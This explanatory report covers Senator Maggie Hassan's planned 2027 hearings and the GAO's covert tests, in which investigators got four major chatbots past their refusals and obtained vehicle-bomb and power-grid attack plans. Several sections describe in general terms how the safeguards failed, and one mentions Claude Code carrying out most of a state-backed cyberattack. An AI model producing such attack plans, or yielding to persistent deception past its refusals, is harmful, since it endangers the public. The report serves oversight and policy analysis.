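# Senator Maggie Hassan's planned January 2027 AI hearings and the GAO report behind them

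## Who is Maggie Hassan, and which institutions are involved?

On 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the nonpartisan agency that audits and investigates for Congress, released a report describing how its investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each to produce a workable plan for an attack in the United States. Senator Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who requested the report, warned that if Congress does not act it is "a question of when — not if" someone will use AI to plan and carry out a major attack. She promised that one of her first hearings in the new Congress, which begins in January 2027, would cover AI risks and ways to improve safety, as Mascaro reported in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) for the Associated Press.

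As of 5 December 2026, Hassan plans to call the hearing as chair of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (the Homeland Security Committee), but she does not hold that post yet. She is due to replace its Republican chair when the Democrats take control of the Senate. The GAO addressed its report to her as the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, which has much weaker powers.

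### Hassan's career

Hassan, born in Boston in 1958, practised law before she went into politics. Her son has cerebral palsy, and she entered politics after becoming a disability-rights advocate while seeking accommodations for him at school. She won a seat in the New Hampshire Senate in 2004, became majority leader in 2008 and lost her seat in 2010. She was elected governor in 2012 and took office in January 2013. In 2016 she unseated the Republican US senator Kelly Ayotte by about 1,000 votes. She has served in the US Senate since 3 January 2017 and won re-election in 2022. Her current six-year term ends in January 2029, as does the two-year Congress that is about to start.

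Hassan has served on the Homeland Security Committee since she entered the Senate. A month after the 2016 election, the public radio network NHPR reported that her first assignments were to that committee and the one on health, education, labor and pensions. When Democrats last controlled the Senate, she chaired the Homeland Security subcommittee on emerging threats and spending. *Committee Assignments*, a web page from her office, still lists her as chair, though her chairmanship ended when Republicans took control in January 2025. The page also lists cybersecurity and drug interdiction among her concerns on the committee. She sits on its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations as well, according to Ballotpedia's *U.S. Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs*.

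### The Government Accountability Office

The GAO is part of the legislative branch and answers to Congress, which founded it in 1921 to check how the executive branch spends public money. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single fifteen-year term, longer than any president can serve. The GAO mostly audits federal programs, but it also runs covert tests, in which investigators pose as ordinary users without the knowledge of the organisation being tested. In earlier tests, it sent fictitious applicants to the federal health insurance marketplace to see whether they could get coverage.

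Under federal law the GAO must investigate a subject if either chamber of Congress orders it to or a committee with jurisdiction asks. The Comptroller General can also open an inquiry without a request. Much of the work starts with a letter from a committee's chair or its ranking member, the most senior member of the minority party, and the GAO gives their requests equal priority. Individual members can also make requests, but these get lower priority. In July 2025, for example, the GAO addressed a report on artificial intelligence (GAO, 2025) to Gary Peters, then as now the ranking member of the Homeland Security Committee, and to Senator Edward Markey, who was listed without a committee title.

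The equal standing of ranking members matters here because Hassan was in the minority throughout this audit. A senator in the minority cannot call a committee hearing or put a bill on the agenda, but she can get federal auditors to spend months on a question she chooses. Hassan has done this more than once. The trade publisher PubKGroup, in *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, reported her request that the GAO examine how the Department of Homeland Security shares personal data with outside parties.

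Mascaro reported that the GAO worked on the AI audit from December 2025 to October 2026. The resulting report, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opens with a letter to "Ranking Member Hassan" dated 16 October. Democrats won the Senate on 3 November, and the GAO released the report to the public on 18 November. Hassan was in the minority when the GAO finished the report and was preparing to run a committee by the time it became public.

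The GAO cannot make anyone act on its findings. It usually makes recommendations, normally to federal agencies. For example, even in the subtitle of *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published in April, the GAO tells agencies that they "should" collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases. The head of an agency that receives a recommendation must write to Congress about what the agency did in response, but the agency may decline to follow it, and the GAO cannot fine it or order a change. The GAO has even less power over private companies, such as chatbot developers. It can interview a company's officials and print their comments, as it did here.

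The GAO report behind Hassan's planned hearings makes no recommendations. Its contents page lists none, and its last chapter before the companies' comments is titled "Concluding Observations". Congress therefore has a finding but no proposed remedy, and anyone who wants one has to write it. GAO offers to brief members on finished reports and answer follow-up questions, and it also advises on legislative proposals about science and technology.

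### Generative AI platforms and their safeguards

The GAO defines generative AI as technology that can create content such as text, images, audio or video when a user prompts it. A prompt is whatever the user enters, usually a question or a description of what they want. A platform here means a website or app through which the public can use this technology. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous quantities of writing which words are likely to follow which, and that composes a new answer each time. A search engine mostly points users to pages that other people wrote, which users then have to read and combine themselves. A generative platform can do much of that combining for them, then revise the result as they ask for more detail.

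GAO wrote that AI saves time for malicious users, as it does for everyone else, and gives less skilled people detailed expertise they lack in sensitive areas. GAO tested OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, the four most-used platforms as of April 2026.

Safeguards are the measures a company takes to stop harmful use of its platform. During training, developers teach the model to refuse certain requests. While the platform is running, separate software can screen prompts and answers, and can block or delete an answer the model has begun to give. The company can also suspend accounts. In its tests, the GAO encountered refusals, removal of information and account suspensions, and used common techniques to get past them on every platform.

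Safeguards let some harmful requests through partly because a prompt reveals little about the person who typed it. An engineer and a saboteur may ask the same question about an electrical substation, and the platform can judge them only by the wording, the rest of the conversation and the account's history. If a company sets the threshold for refusal low, its platform turns away students, novelists and safety inspectors, but a higher threshold lets a patient user with a false story get further. Each developer chooses its own threshold and adjusts it as models and users change.

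### Two committees with different powers

Hassan has been the ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee since January 2025. The committee dates from 1946 and is made up of senators and representatives. It studies the economy and advises Congress. It holds hearings and issues reports, according to Legisletter's *Senator Maggie Hassan, Democratic from New Hampshire*. It cannot send a bill to the floor of either chamber.

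A ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee can still get results, mostly through publicity. In one inquiry, Hassan examined how hard data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, made it for people to opt out. The committee's *Senator Hassan Finds That Data Broker Breaches Cost U.S. Consumers* put the cost of breaches at such firms at more than $20 billion and credited her pressure with getting registered brokers to improve their privacy options. That credit comes from her own side of the committee, so it deserves some caution. She published her findings and relied on embarrassment to make the companies change. The committee cannot follow up with a bill if a company is willing to endure the embarrassment.

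The Homeland Security Committee is a standing committee of the Senate. It can draft and amend bills in its field and send them to the full chamber, consider presidential nominees, and issue subpoenas, which under the current rules require only the chair's decision and notice to the ranking member. Besides the Department of Homeland Security, it covers the general running of the federal government, and Federal News Network, in *HSGAC set for big leadership shakeup*, called it the main committee for the federal workforce, technology and procurement. Senate rules also require it to receive and examine the GAO's reports. A hearing there on the AI tests would therefore fall within its ordinary duties, even though the GAO sent the report to the senior Democrat of a different committee.

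The subject would not be new to members of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. On 30 September 2026, its subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census held a hearing, *Rogue AI*, on attacks by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The witness list included the heads of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test advanced models, along with a Georgetown law professor and an executive of Dragos, a firm that protects industrial systems from hackers. The hearing took place under Republican control, seven weeks before the GAO released its findings.

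### Why Hassan is due to take the chair

The majority party chairs every standing committee in the Senate. Republicans held the majority throughout 2025 and 2026, and Rand Paul of Kentucky chaired the Homeland Security Committee. On election night, 3 November 2026, CBS News projected that Democrats would win the majority, in *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* (2026). In the final count, Democrats took nine seats from Republicans. With two independents who sit with them, they will have 56 of the 100 seats. They also won the House of Representatives and will take control of both chambers when Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, as Hendrix and Jackson note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026).

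Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, chaired the committee for four years until January 2025 and has been its ranking member since. He would probably have become chair again, but in early 2025 he announced that he would not seek reelection, as Defense Daily reported in *Senate Homeland Security Ranking Member Peters Won't Seek Reelection*. His Senate term ends on the day the new Congress begins.

The majority party picks its chairs by a mixture of seniority, party rules and internal votes, with seniority historically counting most, according to *Democrats Flip the Senate*, which the law firm Jenner & Block published the day after the election. Seniority on a committee depends more on how long a senator has served there than on years in the Senate. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, for example, entered the Senate six years before Hassan but joined this committee after her. Hassan's ten years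 on it make her the natural successor to Peters. Her office called her "a senior member of the Committee" in a joint appeal with Peters over government records, *Senators Peters and Hassan Call for DHS to Fully Collect and Retain*. Mascaro's report calls her the incoming chair and mentions no rival.

Before Hassan can become chair, Senate Democrats have to approve their list of committee posts, and then the full Senate has to adopt it, normally by a resolution that names each committee's majority members and its chair. In *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (10 November 2026), the law firm K&L Gates expected lawmakers to settle many questions of committee leadership informally over the following ten weeks and make them formal once the new Congress had met.

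The Senate vote is usually a formality, though it has been delayed before. Democrats gained control of an evenly split Senate on 20 January 2021, but the two parties did not agree on how to organise it until 3 February. Republicans continued to chair committees for those two weeks because Senate rules let committees keep acting until the chamber appoints their successors. A long delay looks unlikely this time, since a party with 56 seats is in a far stronger position than one with 50. It is still four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate, so the minority could hold up the resolution for a while. Until the Senate adopts it, Hassan can announce a hearing and line up witnesses, but she cannot convene the committee as its chair.

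## Why did Hassan ask the GAO to examine malicious use of AI?

Hassan asked the GAO to describe how people could use commercial AI tools maliciously, in ways that would worsen national security threats and economic harms, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). She had been warning about terrorists' use of AI since at least December 2024. In the month the audit began, she also pressed the White House about hacking by AI and pressed seven technology companies about scams.

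Neither Hassan's request letter nor its date appears to be public. The GAO's audit report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), summarises the request as one to review "issues related to the malicious use of AI". It then gives a narrower objective, close to the one FedScoop reported. The GAO usually works out an audit's objectives with the requester's staff, so the narrower wording may be partly the GAO's. Hassan's press release of 18 November, carried by Targeted News Service, announces a push for AI safety legislation in the new Congress.

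The audit began in December 2025, so Hassan must have made her request by then. She may have made it well before that, since the GAO has to accept a request and find staff for it before work can start. This makes it hard to tie the request to any one event, and it may even predate Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that hackers had used Claude to run most of a cyberattack campaign.

The GAO's objective was only to describe what is possible. It did not cover how likely an attack is, how much AI adds to what an attacker could find with a search engine, or what the government should do. A demonstration was therefore enough to meet it. After talking to experts, the GAO chose one scenario for each kind of harm, a bomb for national security and an attack on the electrical grid for the economy, and tried both on the four platforms in spring 2026. The objective probably includes economic harm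 partly because of Hassan's position on the Joint Economic Committee, which has no particular responsibility for terrorism.

Kevin Walsh, who directs the GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, said in an agency video that the study departed somewhat from the GAO's normal reviews of government functions, FedScoop reported. When the GAO audits a federal program, it can use the program's records. For this study, the auditors wanted to know how private companies' products would respond to a malicious user, so they tested the products.

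Hassan's earlier work on AI is a better guide to why she asked the GAO to examine malicious use than her reaction to the results. After their release, she said that what the testers obtained could be deadly in the hands of a real terrorist, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

### From a 2023 hearing to a bill on extreme risks

On 19 September 2023, as chair of the Homeland Security subcommittee on emerging threats and spending, Hassan held a hearing on the dangers of advanced technology to national security. Her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery by Chair Maggie Hassan* (2023) began with a tribute to Mitt Romney of Utah, the subcommittee's senior Republican, who was due to retire from the Senate. Fifteen months later, she and Romney introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act with Democrat Jack Reed,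 Republican Jerry Moran, and independent Angus King.

The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, an announcement from Hassan's office. It would have applied only to frontier models, which the sponsors defined as the most advanced models and said had not yet been developed. It addressed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats.

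The new office would have written a test for developers to run on their own models before release. Its head would then have had 90 days to review a model's safeguards against the five threats, with a presumption that the model would win approval. Other provisions covered the industry around the models:

- Developers would have had to meet cybersecurity standards, to keep others from stealing their models.
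- Data centers that train the most advanced models would have had to report their owners and locations.
- Companies that rent out computing power would have had to check the identity of foreign customers.

Developers that failed to comply would have faced penalties.

In her statement on the bill, Hassan had already named the danger the GAO would later examine: "the misuse of this technology by terrorists or criminal organizations". But the bill would have missed much of what the GAO tested. Its five threats do not include a car bomb made from conventional explosives or a rifle attack on an electrical substation. The sponsors worried that future models might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, while the GAO tested publicly available services on more familiar kinds of attack.

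The bill had no realistic chance of passing because its sponsors introduced it in the last weeks of a Congress. It expired when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Romney, whose Senate term ended the same day, had called it a starting point for discussion with the incoming administration.

Hassan has also promoted AI. At her first hearing as ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, she spoke about using AI and data to save public money, as her office reported in *Ranking Member Hassan Highlights Bipartisan Ways to Cut Waste, Fraud, and Abuse*. *Senator Hassan, Colleagues Introduce the Bipartisan AI Workforce PREPARE Act* describes a bill she helped introduce to improve federal agencies' estimates of how AI will affect jobs.

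### The letters of December 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a campaign against 30 organisations that September, including government agencies in several countries. It attributed the attacks with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers directed Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, to carry out the operation, and it did 80 to 90 percent of the work without human involvement. Several of the attacks succeeded.

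On 2 December, Hassan and Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, sent six questions to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose White House office helps coordinate the government's defence against cyberattacks (Hassan and Ernst, 2025). They asked when Anthropic had told the government about the campaign, which agencies were responding, and whether the hackers had targeted or broken into US agencies or contractors. They also asked whether Cairncross had heard of similar attacks, how his office would work with AI companies to limit them, and how Congress could help.

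The senators asked for answers by 9 January 2026. Cairncross's office did not immediately comment when Cybersecurity Dive asked about the letter, and it is unclear whether the senators got a reply. They had cited only Anthropic's own report for the facts of the attack, so their questions depended largely on the company's decision to publish it.

In her next letters, written on 11 December with Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, Hassan asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Perplexity about their efforts to stop scammers from using their products, according to MLex's *US Sens. Hawley, Hassan urge AI companies to detail scam-prevention efforts* (2025). The letter to Anthropic, which the Joint Economic Committee (2025) published, cites FBI figures showing that reported losses to suspected scams and other cybercrime rose from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $16.6 billion in 2024.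 It also describes a scheme that took about $20,000 from three families in New Hampshire, Hassan's state, by convincing them that relatives were in trouble. A New York man went to prison for his part in the scheme, and victims said the callers had used AI to imitate a relative's voice.

The letter contains 16 numbered requests, many with several parts. The senators asked how much Anthropic spends on preventing scams and how many people work on it. For each model, they requested yearly counts of violations caught by Anthropic's own tools, violations reported by users or outsiders, and accounts the company had suspended. They also asked how Anthropic checks who its users are, how it stops banned users from opening new accounts, and when it alerts the police. Several requests dealt with personal data, such as whether stolen records end up in training data.

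Some of the requests concerned whether users could get past AI safeguards, which the GAO would later test. Hassan and Hawley asked how many answers from Anthropic's models had broken the company's rules on scams, and what share of those answers came from prompts that the rules allowed. A high share would mean that screening prompts for forbidden requests was not enough, because people were getting harmful answers with requests that looked innocent. The senators also asked how the company distinguishes a business's mass email from a scammer's. They cited press reports that users had used clever phrasing to trick AI programs into doing forbidden tasks. Within months, the GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of platforms from four of the seven companies.

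The companies had until 14 January 2026 to reply, and no replies appear to be public. A letter like this is a request, so a company can leave out an awkward number or define a violation narrowly, and an outsider has little means of checking. The Joint Economic Committee continued its inquiry into scams anyway. In May 2026 its Republican chairman, Representative David Schweikert, joined Hassan in sending detailed questions to AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, according to PBS's *As losses from scams surge, Congress asks telecoms to do more*.

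A company can choose what to reveal when it answers a letter, but not when it is tested covertly. This may be part of why Hassan wanted a GAO audit, though she does not appear to have said so. The audit began before either deadline for a reply had passed, so frustration with unanswered letters cannot have been the reason.

Later in December 2025, Hassan and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act, which her office described in *Senators Hassan, Banks Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Increase AI Security*. It would have the Department of Homeland Security run two research competitions, with $10 million over five years. One would reward work on interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their decisions, and the other work on adversarial robustness, a system's ability to withstand attempts to manipulate it. Poor robustness let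 the GAO's investigators get past safeguards. The bill would fund research on that problem but would not require any company to fix it.

### What the GAO had already said

The GAO had doubts about safeguards before it tested any. Its *Generative AI Training, Development, and Deployment Considerations* (2024) reported that commercial developers recognised that their models might be open to attack even though they monitored them continuously after release.

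In December 2025, the month the audit began, GAO published a short briefing on malicious use of generative AI. GAO wrote that developers' incentives are mainly to improve performance, and that addressing security problems such as malicious use comes second. It added that developers would have to keep finding and fixing vulnerabilities to prevent further misuse.

The GAO ended the briefing with questions for policymakers. It asked how benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) or auditing tools could encourage security research, which guidelines would best ensure responsible use, and how closely generative AI systems follow existing guidance. Finally, it asked what to do about malicious use as agencies and businesses build generative AI into their computer systems.

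The auditors therefore had good reason to expect to get past the safeguards. The covert tests gave them examples from products that millions of people use, which the briefing had not offered. The tests could not settle the point about incentives. A safeguard may fail because a company has spent too little on it or because nobody yet knows how to build a better one, and a tester can't tell which from the failure.

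### A Republican request on AI and terrorism

The GAO addressed the audit report to Hassan alone, but some Republicans shared her concern about its subject. She had a Republican partner for both sets of letters and for the bills on extreme risks and AI security. While the audit was under way, August Pfluger of Texas, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security subcommittee on counterterrorism and intelligence, asked the GAO about much the same danger in a letter to the acting Comptroller General on 17 March 2026. Pfluger has also sponsored a bill on assessing terrorists' use of AI.

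In the letter, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published, Pfluger argued that generative AI lets extremists produce large amounts of propaganda and recruitment material cheaply. He was also worried about AI agents, because they could keep such efforts going and adapt them as events unfold. The challenges of countering these threats, he wrote, "are not well understood". He asked the GAO to examine three things:

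- what is known about how AI has changed the ability of violent extremists and other illicit actors to conduct terrorist activities;
- how their use of AI has changed the efforts of federal law enforcement and intelligence agencies to prevent terrorism;
- how those agencies work with technology companies to detect, disrupt and limit such use.

Investigators in Hassan's audit posed as attackers, while Pfluger wants to know about real attackers. If a platform gives a bomb plan to a patient tester, an extremist could presumably get one too, but the test cannot show whether any extremist has tried or whether AI's help was decisive. Answering Pfluger's question would require evidence from criminal cases and intelligence.

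Pfluger's other two questions are about the government, which Hassan's audit left out, and are closer to the GAO's ordinary work. His request also covers a wider range of technology than hers, including AI agents and propaganda as well as attack planning. However, he asked about terrorism but not economic harm, so his request is narrower in that respect.

It is unclear how far the GAO has got with Pfluger's request. If it has not reported before Hassan's hearing, senators will have its evidence on what the platforms can produce, but no GAO study of how extremists use them or how well federal agencies are keeping up.

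## What did the GAO test, what did it find, and how did the companies reply?

The GAO's evidence comes from four covert tests, one on each platform. Investigators posed as ordinary users and tried to get each platform to help them plan an attack (Meyer, 2026, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*). All four platforms produced a plan that the GAO judged sufficient to carry out an attack.

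### How the GAO set up the tests

The GAO chose the four platforms by their usage statistics, which kept the tests close to what an ordinary person would use. This left out smaller services and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The results do not apply to open-weight models because no company can screen the prompts people type into a downloaded copy or suspend their accounts.

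The auditors randomly assigned two of the four platforms to a scenario involving a bomb intended to cause mass casualties, and the other two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid. Because the assignment was random, the auditors could not pick the scenario that would embarrass a particular company most.

Researchers usually also randomise to compare groups. In a drug trial with hundreds of patients in each group, random assignment evens out most other differences, so a large gap in the results probably comes from the drug. Two platforms per scenario are far too few for that, and no platform faced both scenarios. If one had resisted, nobody could have told whether its safeguards were better or its subject was harder.

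The auditors also gave each platform a random letter from A to D and reported the results only by letter. All four platforms produced plans, but readers cannot match a plan to a company. The GAO withheld this information and its methods to avoid giving would-be attackers a guide, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), which summarises reporting by the news channel MS NOW. The GAO also redacted specific results and information about the models, ABC News reported. It replaced some of the platforms' output with a re-created, redacted timeline, a modified image and a simulated map.

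Because the report identifies platforms only by letter, it does not help attackers pick the most helpful platform or schools pick the safest chatbot for their pupils. Outside researchers cannot repeat the tests without the prompts, which the report withholds. The secrecy would have done more harm if only some platforms had resisted the tests, because readers could not have told which companies had working safeguards. Since the results did not divide that way, the letters mainly hide how hard the investigators had to work on each platform.

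The GAO says only that it ran the tests in spring 2026. ABC News puts them in April and Raw Story in May, and both may be right if the testing lasted several weeks. Companies update their platforms often, so a test can only show how the version running that day behaved.

### What the platforms produced

Platforms A and B each produced a plan for a bomb in a vehicle. Platform C produced a plan to attack the grid with a drone, and Platform D produced one to attack it with firearms. All four plans named specific places. The two bomb plans also gave an exact date and time, while Platform D suggested only a season. The grid plans came with a map and an image. According to ABC News, the GAO wrote that one bomb plan contained enough to help someone build a very large device and avoid detection.

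Each platform's plan took less than 12 hours to produce, so the four together may have taken almost 48 hours, not counting the time the auditors spent checking them afterwards. The GAO cautioned that the time could vary for many reasons, including the topic and the user's experience. The 12-hour limit therefore applies only to these investigators and these two subjects, and a newcomer might need much longer or give up.

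The prompts set off some kind of safeguard on every platform. Each chatbot refused to help at first, Raw Story reported. One platform locked the GAO's account, but only after supplying the information. Another erased parts of a conversation about weaknesses in the grid, possibly by mistake. The investigators got past the safeguards on all four platforms using well-known techniques.

How useful a safeguard is depends on when it acts. A refusal keeps the information from the user if the user can't get around it. A suspension after the model has answered leaves the user with that answer, but it stops them from asking for corrections and may alert the company's staff. Deleting part of a conversation does even less, since the user may already have copied it. If the deletion in the GAO's test was an error, it isn't evidence that a safeguard worked.

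Walsh, the GAO's director of technology audits, said the safeguards "failed" in "our single test of each of these companies", according to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), a machine-written comparison of how 11 outlets covered the story. In its report, the GAO instead wrote that its prompts triggered the safeguards and that it then circumvented them.

The written version is more useful for fixing the problem. In these tests, the platforms' software flagged at least some of the requests, but the investigators could carry on after a refusal and still get what they wanted. This suggests measures that consider the whole conversation, or that stop a user sooner after repeated refusals. If the platforms had answered every prompt without objection, their developers would instead need better ways to detect harmful requests. The distinction matters less for the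 public, because the investigators ended up with a plan either way.

### How the GAO checked the plans

A chatbot can write a fluent plan that involves a nonexistent building or a device that wouldn't work, so the GAO checked the plans it received through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Investigators visited sites to see whether the plans were accurate, Mascaro reported, and consulted a bomb squad commander from a major metropolitan fire department, according to ABC News. Experts also helped the GAO decide which parts of the plans it could safely validate.

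These methods suit different kinds of claims. Desk research can confirm that a place exists, and a visit can show whether its surroundings match the description. Because trying out weapons instructions would be dangerous, an expert can instead judge whether they would work.

The checks turned up mistakes. In one case the platform had put roads in the wrong places, and in another the investigators found high walls that would have made the targets hard to see. The GAO still concluded that it could verify that the information was sufficient to plan and execute an attack for all four platforms. It evidently thought an attacker could find the mistakes and work around them.

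That seems fair for a wall, which anyone who visits will notice. But the mistakes also show that the plans were unfinished. An attacker who trusted the platform completely could have failed because of them, while one who visited to check would have spent extra time and might have drawn attention. The GAO's auditors had the time and expert help to find out which details were wrong.

The GAO wrote in its summary that the platforms produced "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor" with planning and executing attacks. This is a weak claim, since a street map or a chemistry textbook might also assist an attacker. The GAO also made a stronger claim, that the information was sufficient, which implies that an attacker would need to find out little else. That claim depends on the judgement of the auditors and their experts, and an outsider cannot assess it without details that the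 GAO had good reason to withhold.

Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the word "viable" in the report's title is a prediction. An attacker would also need money, practical skill and the nerve to go through with it, and could make mistakes that no document would prevent. The GAO could hardly have carried out the plans itself, and its task was to describe what someone could get from AI. Expert review is a reasonable way to judge that, but it cannot show how many people who started with one of these plans would succeed.

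### What four successes in four tries can show

The GAO tested each platform once and acknowledged in its report that its sample was not statistically significant, according to The Stochastic Parrot. It did not estimate how often safeguards fail, and its tests are too few to support such an estimate, though they still rule out some possibilities.

If every test of this kind has the same chance, *p*, of ending with a usable plan, and the result of one test does not affect the others, then the chance of four successes in four tests is *p* × *p* × *p* × *p*, or *p*⁴.

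| If the chance of success in each test is | the chance of four successes in four is |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 75% | 32% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 99% | 96% |

Four successes in a row would be very unlikely if investigators like these succeeded only a quarter of the time, but unsurprising if they succeeded three quarters of the time. A common convention in statistics is to reject a success rate if it would produce a result this extreme less than 5 percent of the time. By that standard, the GAO's results rule out success rates below about 47 percent. Four successes are too few to show whether such a team would defeat the safeguards half the time or every time.

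The results show far less about any single company. By the same standard, one success in one try rules out only a chance of success below 5 percent. Nobody could use the tests to rank the four companies, even if the GAO revealed which letter belonged to which company.

The calculation also makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is, because the tests were probably not independent. If the same investigators worked on several platforms, they could have applied what they learned on the earlier ones to the later ones. The tests also aren't a random sample of what malicious users do. The auditors tried only two subjects, and a platform might guard others, such as biological weapons, more or less strictly. The 47 percent is therefore a lower limit only for teams like the GAO's, working on similar subjects in spring 2026.

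Failing a test is also different from failing to block a single prompt, since a test could last for hours and include many prompts, some of which the platform refused. If a platform blocked 99 of every 100 harmful prompts, and each prompt's outcome were independent, a user who sent 300 of them would get at least one harmful answer about 95 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, and real prompts are not independent, since users can learn from each refusal and companies can suspend them partway through. But they show how a company could truthfully report that it blocks nearly all harmful requests even though a persistent tester defeats its safeguards in almost every test.

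A single success is enough to disprove a claim that a platform's safeguards always work. The GAO had a success with each of four companies that train their own models and write their own rules, so the weakness is not limited to one careless developer. This is the firmest result of the tests, and it does not depend on any estimate of *p*.

How well the result applies to real attackers depends partly on who the testers were. GAO investigators have experience posing as other people and could consult experts. To test its claim that AI makes up for a lack of skill, the GAO would have needed less skilled testers, because a novice might accept a refusal or fail to recognise a wrong answer.

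On the other hand, the investigators used common techniques, so a newcomer would not have had to invent them. Real attackers may also have advantages that the GAO's team lacked, since they can spend weeks on the task instead of hours and switch to another platform when one blocks them. If each of four platforms stopped half of all attempts, again independently, someone who tried all four would get a plan from at least one about 94 percent of the time.

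### What the companies replied

The GAO interviewed officials from all four companies and printed a letter from each as an appendix. Anthropic's letter is about six pages long, OpenAI's four, Google's three and SpaceXAI's one. ABC News reported that the companies told the GAO they test their systems continually, rely on several layers of protection and have improved their models and safeguards since the spring. According to Raw Story, they also conceded that people can extract dangerous information from their products, though they disputed parts of the report.

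Anthropic accepted that a persistent tester who lies about the purpose of a request can get harmful material from an AI system, and wrote that "we take the finding seriously", as Mascaro reported. It added that it could not verify the GAO's findings. These statements are compatible, because a company can accept that its safeguards can be beaten without knowing whether its own platform produced a workable plan in this case.

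To find out, Anthropic would presumably have to identify the conversation in its records and ask its own experts to assess the answers. The GAO shared its findings with companies that asked for them, according to ABC News, but those findings may not have included a full transcript. Until someone outside the GAO can examine the conversations, the public has to trust the auditors' judgment that the plans were workable. That judgment is quite credible, because the GAO has no product to sell and has a reputation for care to protect. Anthropic's concession is also some evidence for the GAO's general point, because the company had an interest in denying it.

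Google replied that the GAO had tested earlier models and that "we continue to improve our models". The first point is fair, as it would be for any audit of this kind. The GAO dated its report 16 October, about five or six months after the tests, and the public couldn't read it until a month later. AI companies can replace a model in less time than that, so the report doesn't establish what Gemini, or any of the other platforms, would do today.

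The problem may not have gone away. A newer model may have better safeguards, but it may also be more capable, so anything that gets past them would be more useful to an attacker. Google's reply would be stronger if a new test supported it, ideally one run by people who do not work for Google. The GAO's investigators needed less than 12 hours to prompt each platform, so repeating that part would not take long, though the expert checks and site visits would add time.

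OpenAI struck a conciliatory tone, welcoming the opportunity to respond to the GAO's findings, "as well as the work that remains". The company thereby acknowledged that its safeguards are unfinished, but outsiders can't judge from that phrase when they would be good enough.

SpaceXAI wrote that it "continues to work diligently" to improve safety with each new model. According to Raw Story, it also said that the GAO had used a paid US account and that such accounts have a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. If so, the GAO's result for Grok may not apply to free accounts or to users in other countries.

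There are sensible reasons to treat paying customers as less risky, since a payment can help identify them and most people who plan a crime would rather not leave a record. But an attacker can buy a subscription too, perhaps with someone else's card, and if paid accounts have looser rules, that gets them around the stricter ones. The GAO tested a product that SpaceXAI sells to the public, under rules the company chose.

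Raw Story reported the most important objection in the companies' letters, which was that the GAO had no control group to show whether investigators could have found the same material with a search engine. The GAO could have recruited people with similar skills and given half of them a chatbot and a search engine, and the other half only the search engine. Experts would then have graded their plans without knowing who had used the chatbot. The difference between the two groups' grades would measure the uplift, or how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other sources they already have.

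The GAO's tests had no comparison group working without AI, so they cannot measure uplift, which is how much AI adds to what attackers can already find. On its web page about the report, the GAO concedes part of the companies' argument by saying that the information "wasn't new", but it says the platforms could combine it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The advantage it claims for attackers is therefore speed. The tests support "hours", but "weeks or months" looks like an estimate because nobody was timed on the same task without AI, and a skilled person with a search engine might be quicker than that.

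### What the GAO concluded

The GAO kept its main conclusion after receiving the companies' comments. About four pages of the report cover their views and the GAO's evaluation of them. The GAO wrote that AI providers will continue to refine their safeguards, but that "in its current state, this technology can potentially be dangerous". It also called misuse of the technology "a growing risk to national and economic security", as Mascaro reported. When Walsh presented the findings to reporters, he said the companies had assured the GAO that they were concerned about misuse and were researching it, but that the GAO still considered the technology dangerous in its present form.

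The tests support the first part of this conclusion well. Four platforms gave out information that people with relevant expertise considered dangerous, and none of the companies' published objections gives a reason to think otherwise. The tests alone don't show that the risk is "growing", because the GAO took one measurement and would need at least two to show growth. The risk may well be growing, because more people use these platforms and the models are becoming more capable. But safeguards are changing too, and repeating the same tests on newer models would be the simplest way to find out which is changing faster.

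The GAO also wrote that the potential benefits of the technology are "immense", and it did not call for the companies to withdraw or restrict their platforms. The GAO normally tracks what agencies do about its recommendations, often for years, and publishes their progress. This report makes no recommendations, so the GAO has nothing to track. The companies said they had strengthened their safeguards since the spring, but the report does not commit anyone to checking whether the changes work.

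## Is an AI-assisted attack a question of "when, not if"?

"If Congress does not act," Hassan said in the statement that Mascaro quoted, it is "a question of when — not if" someone will use AI to plan and carry out a major attack. Without the opening condition, the warning implies that nobody can prevent such an attack, but Hassan was arguing for legislation to do so.

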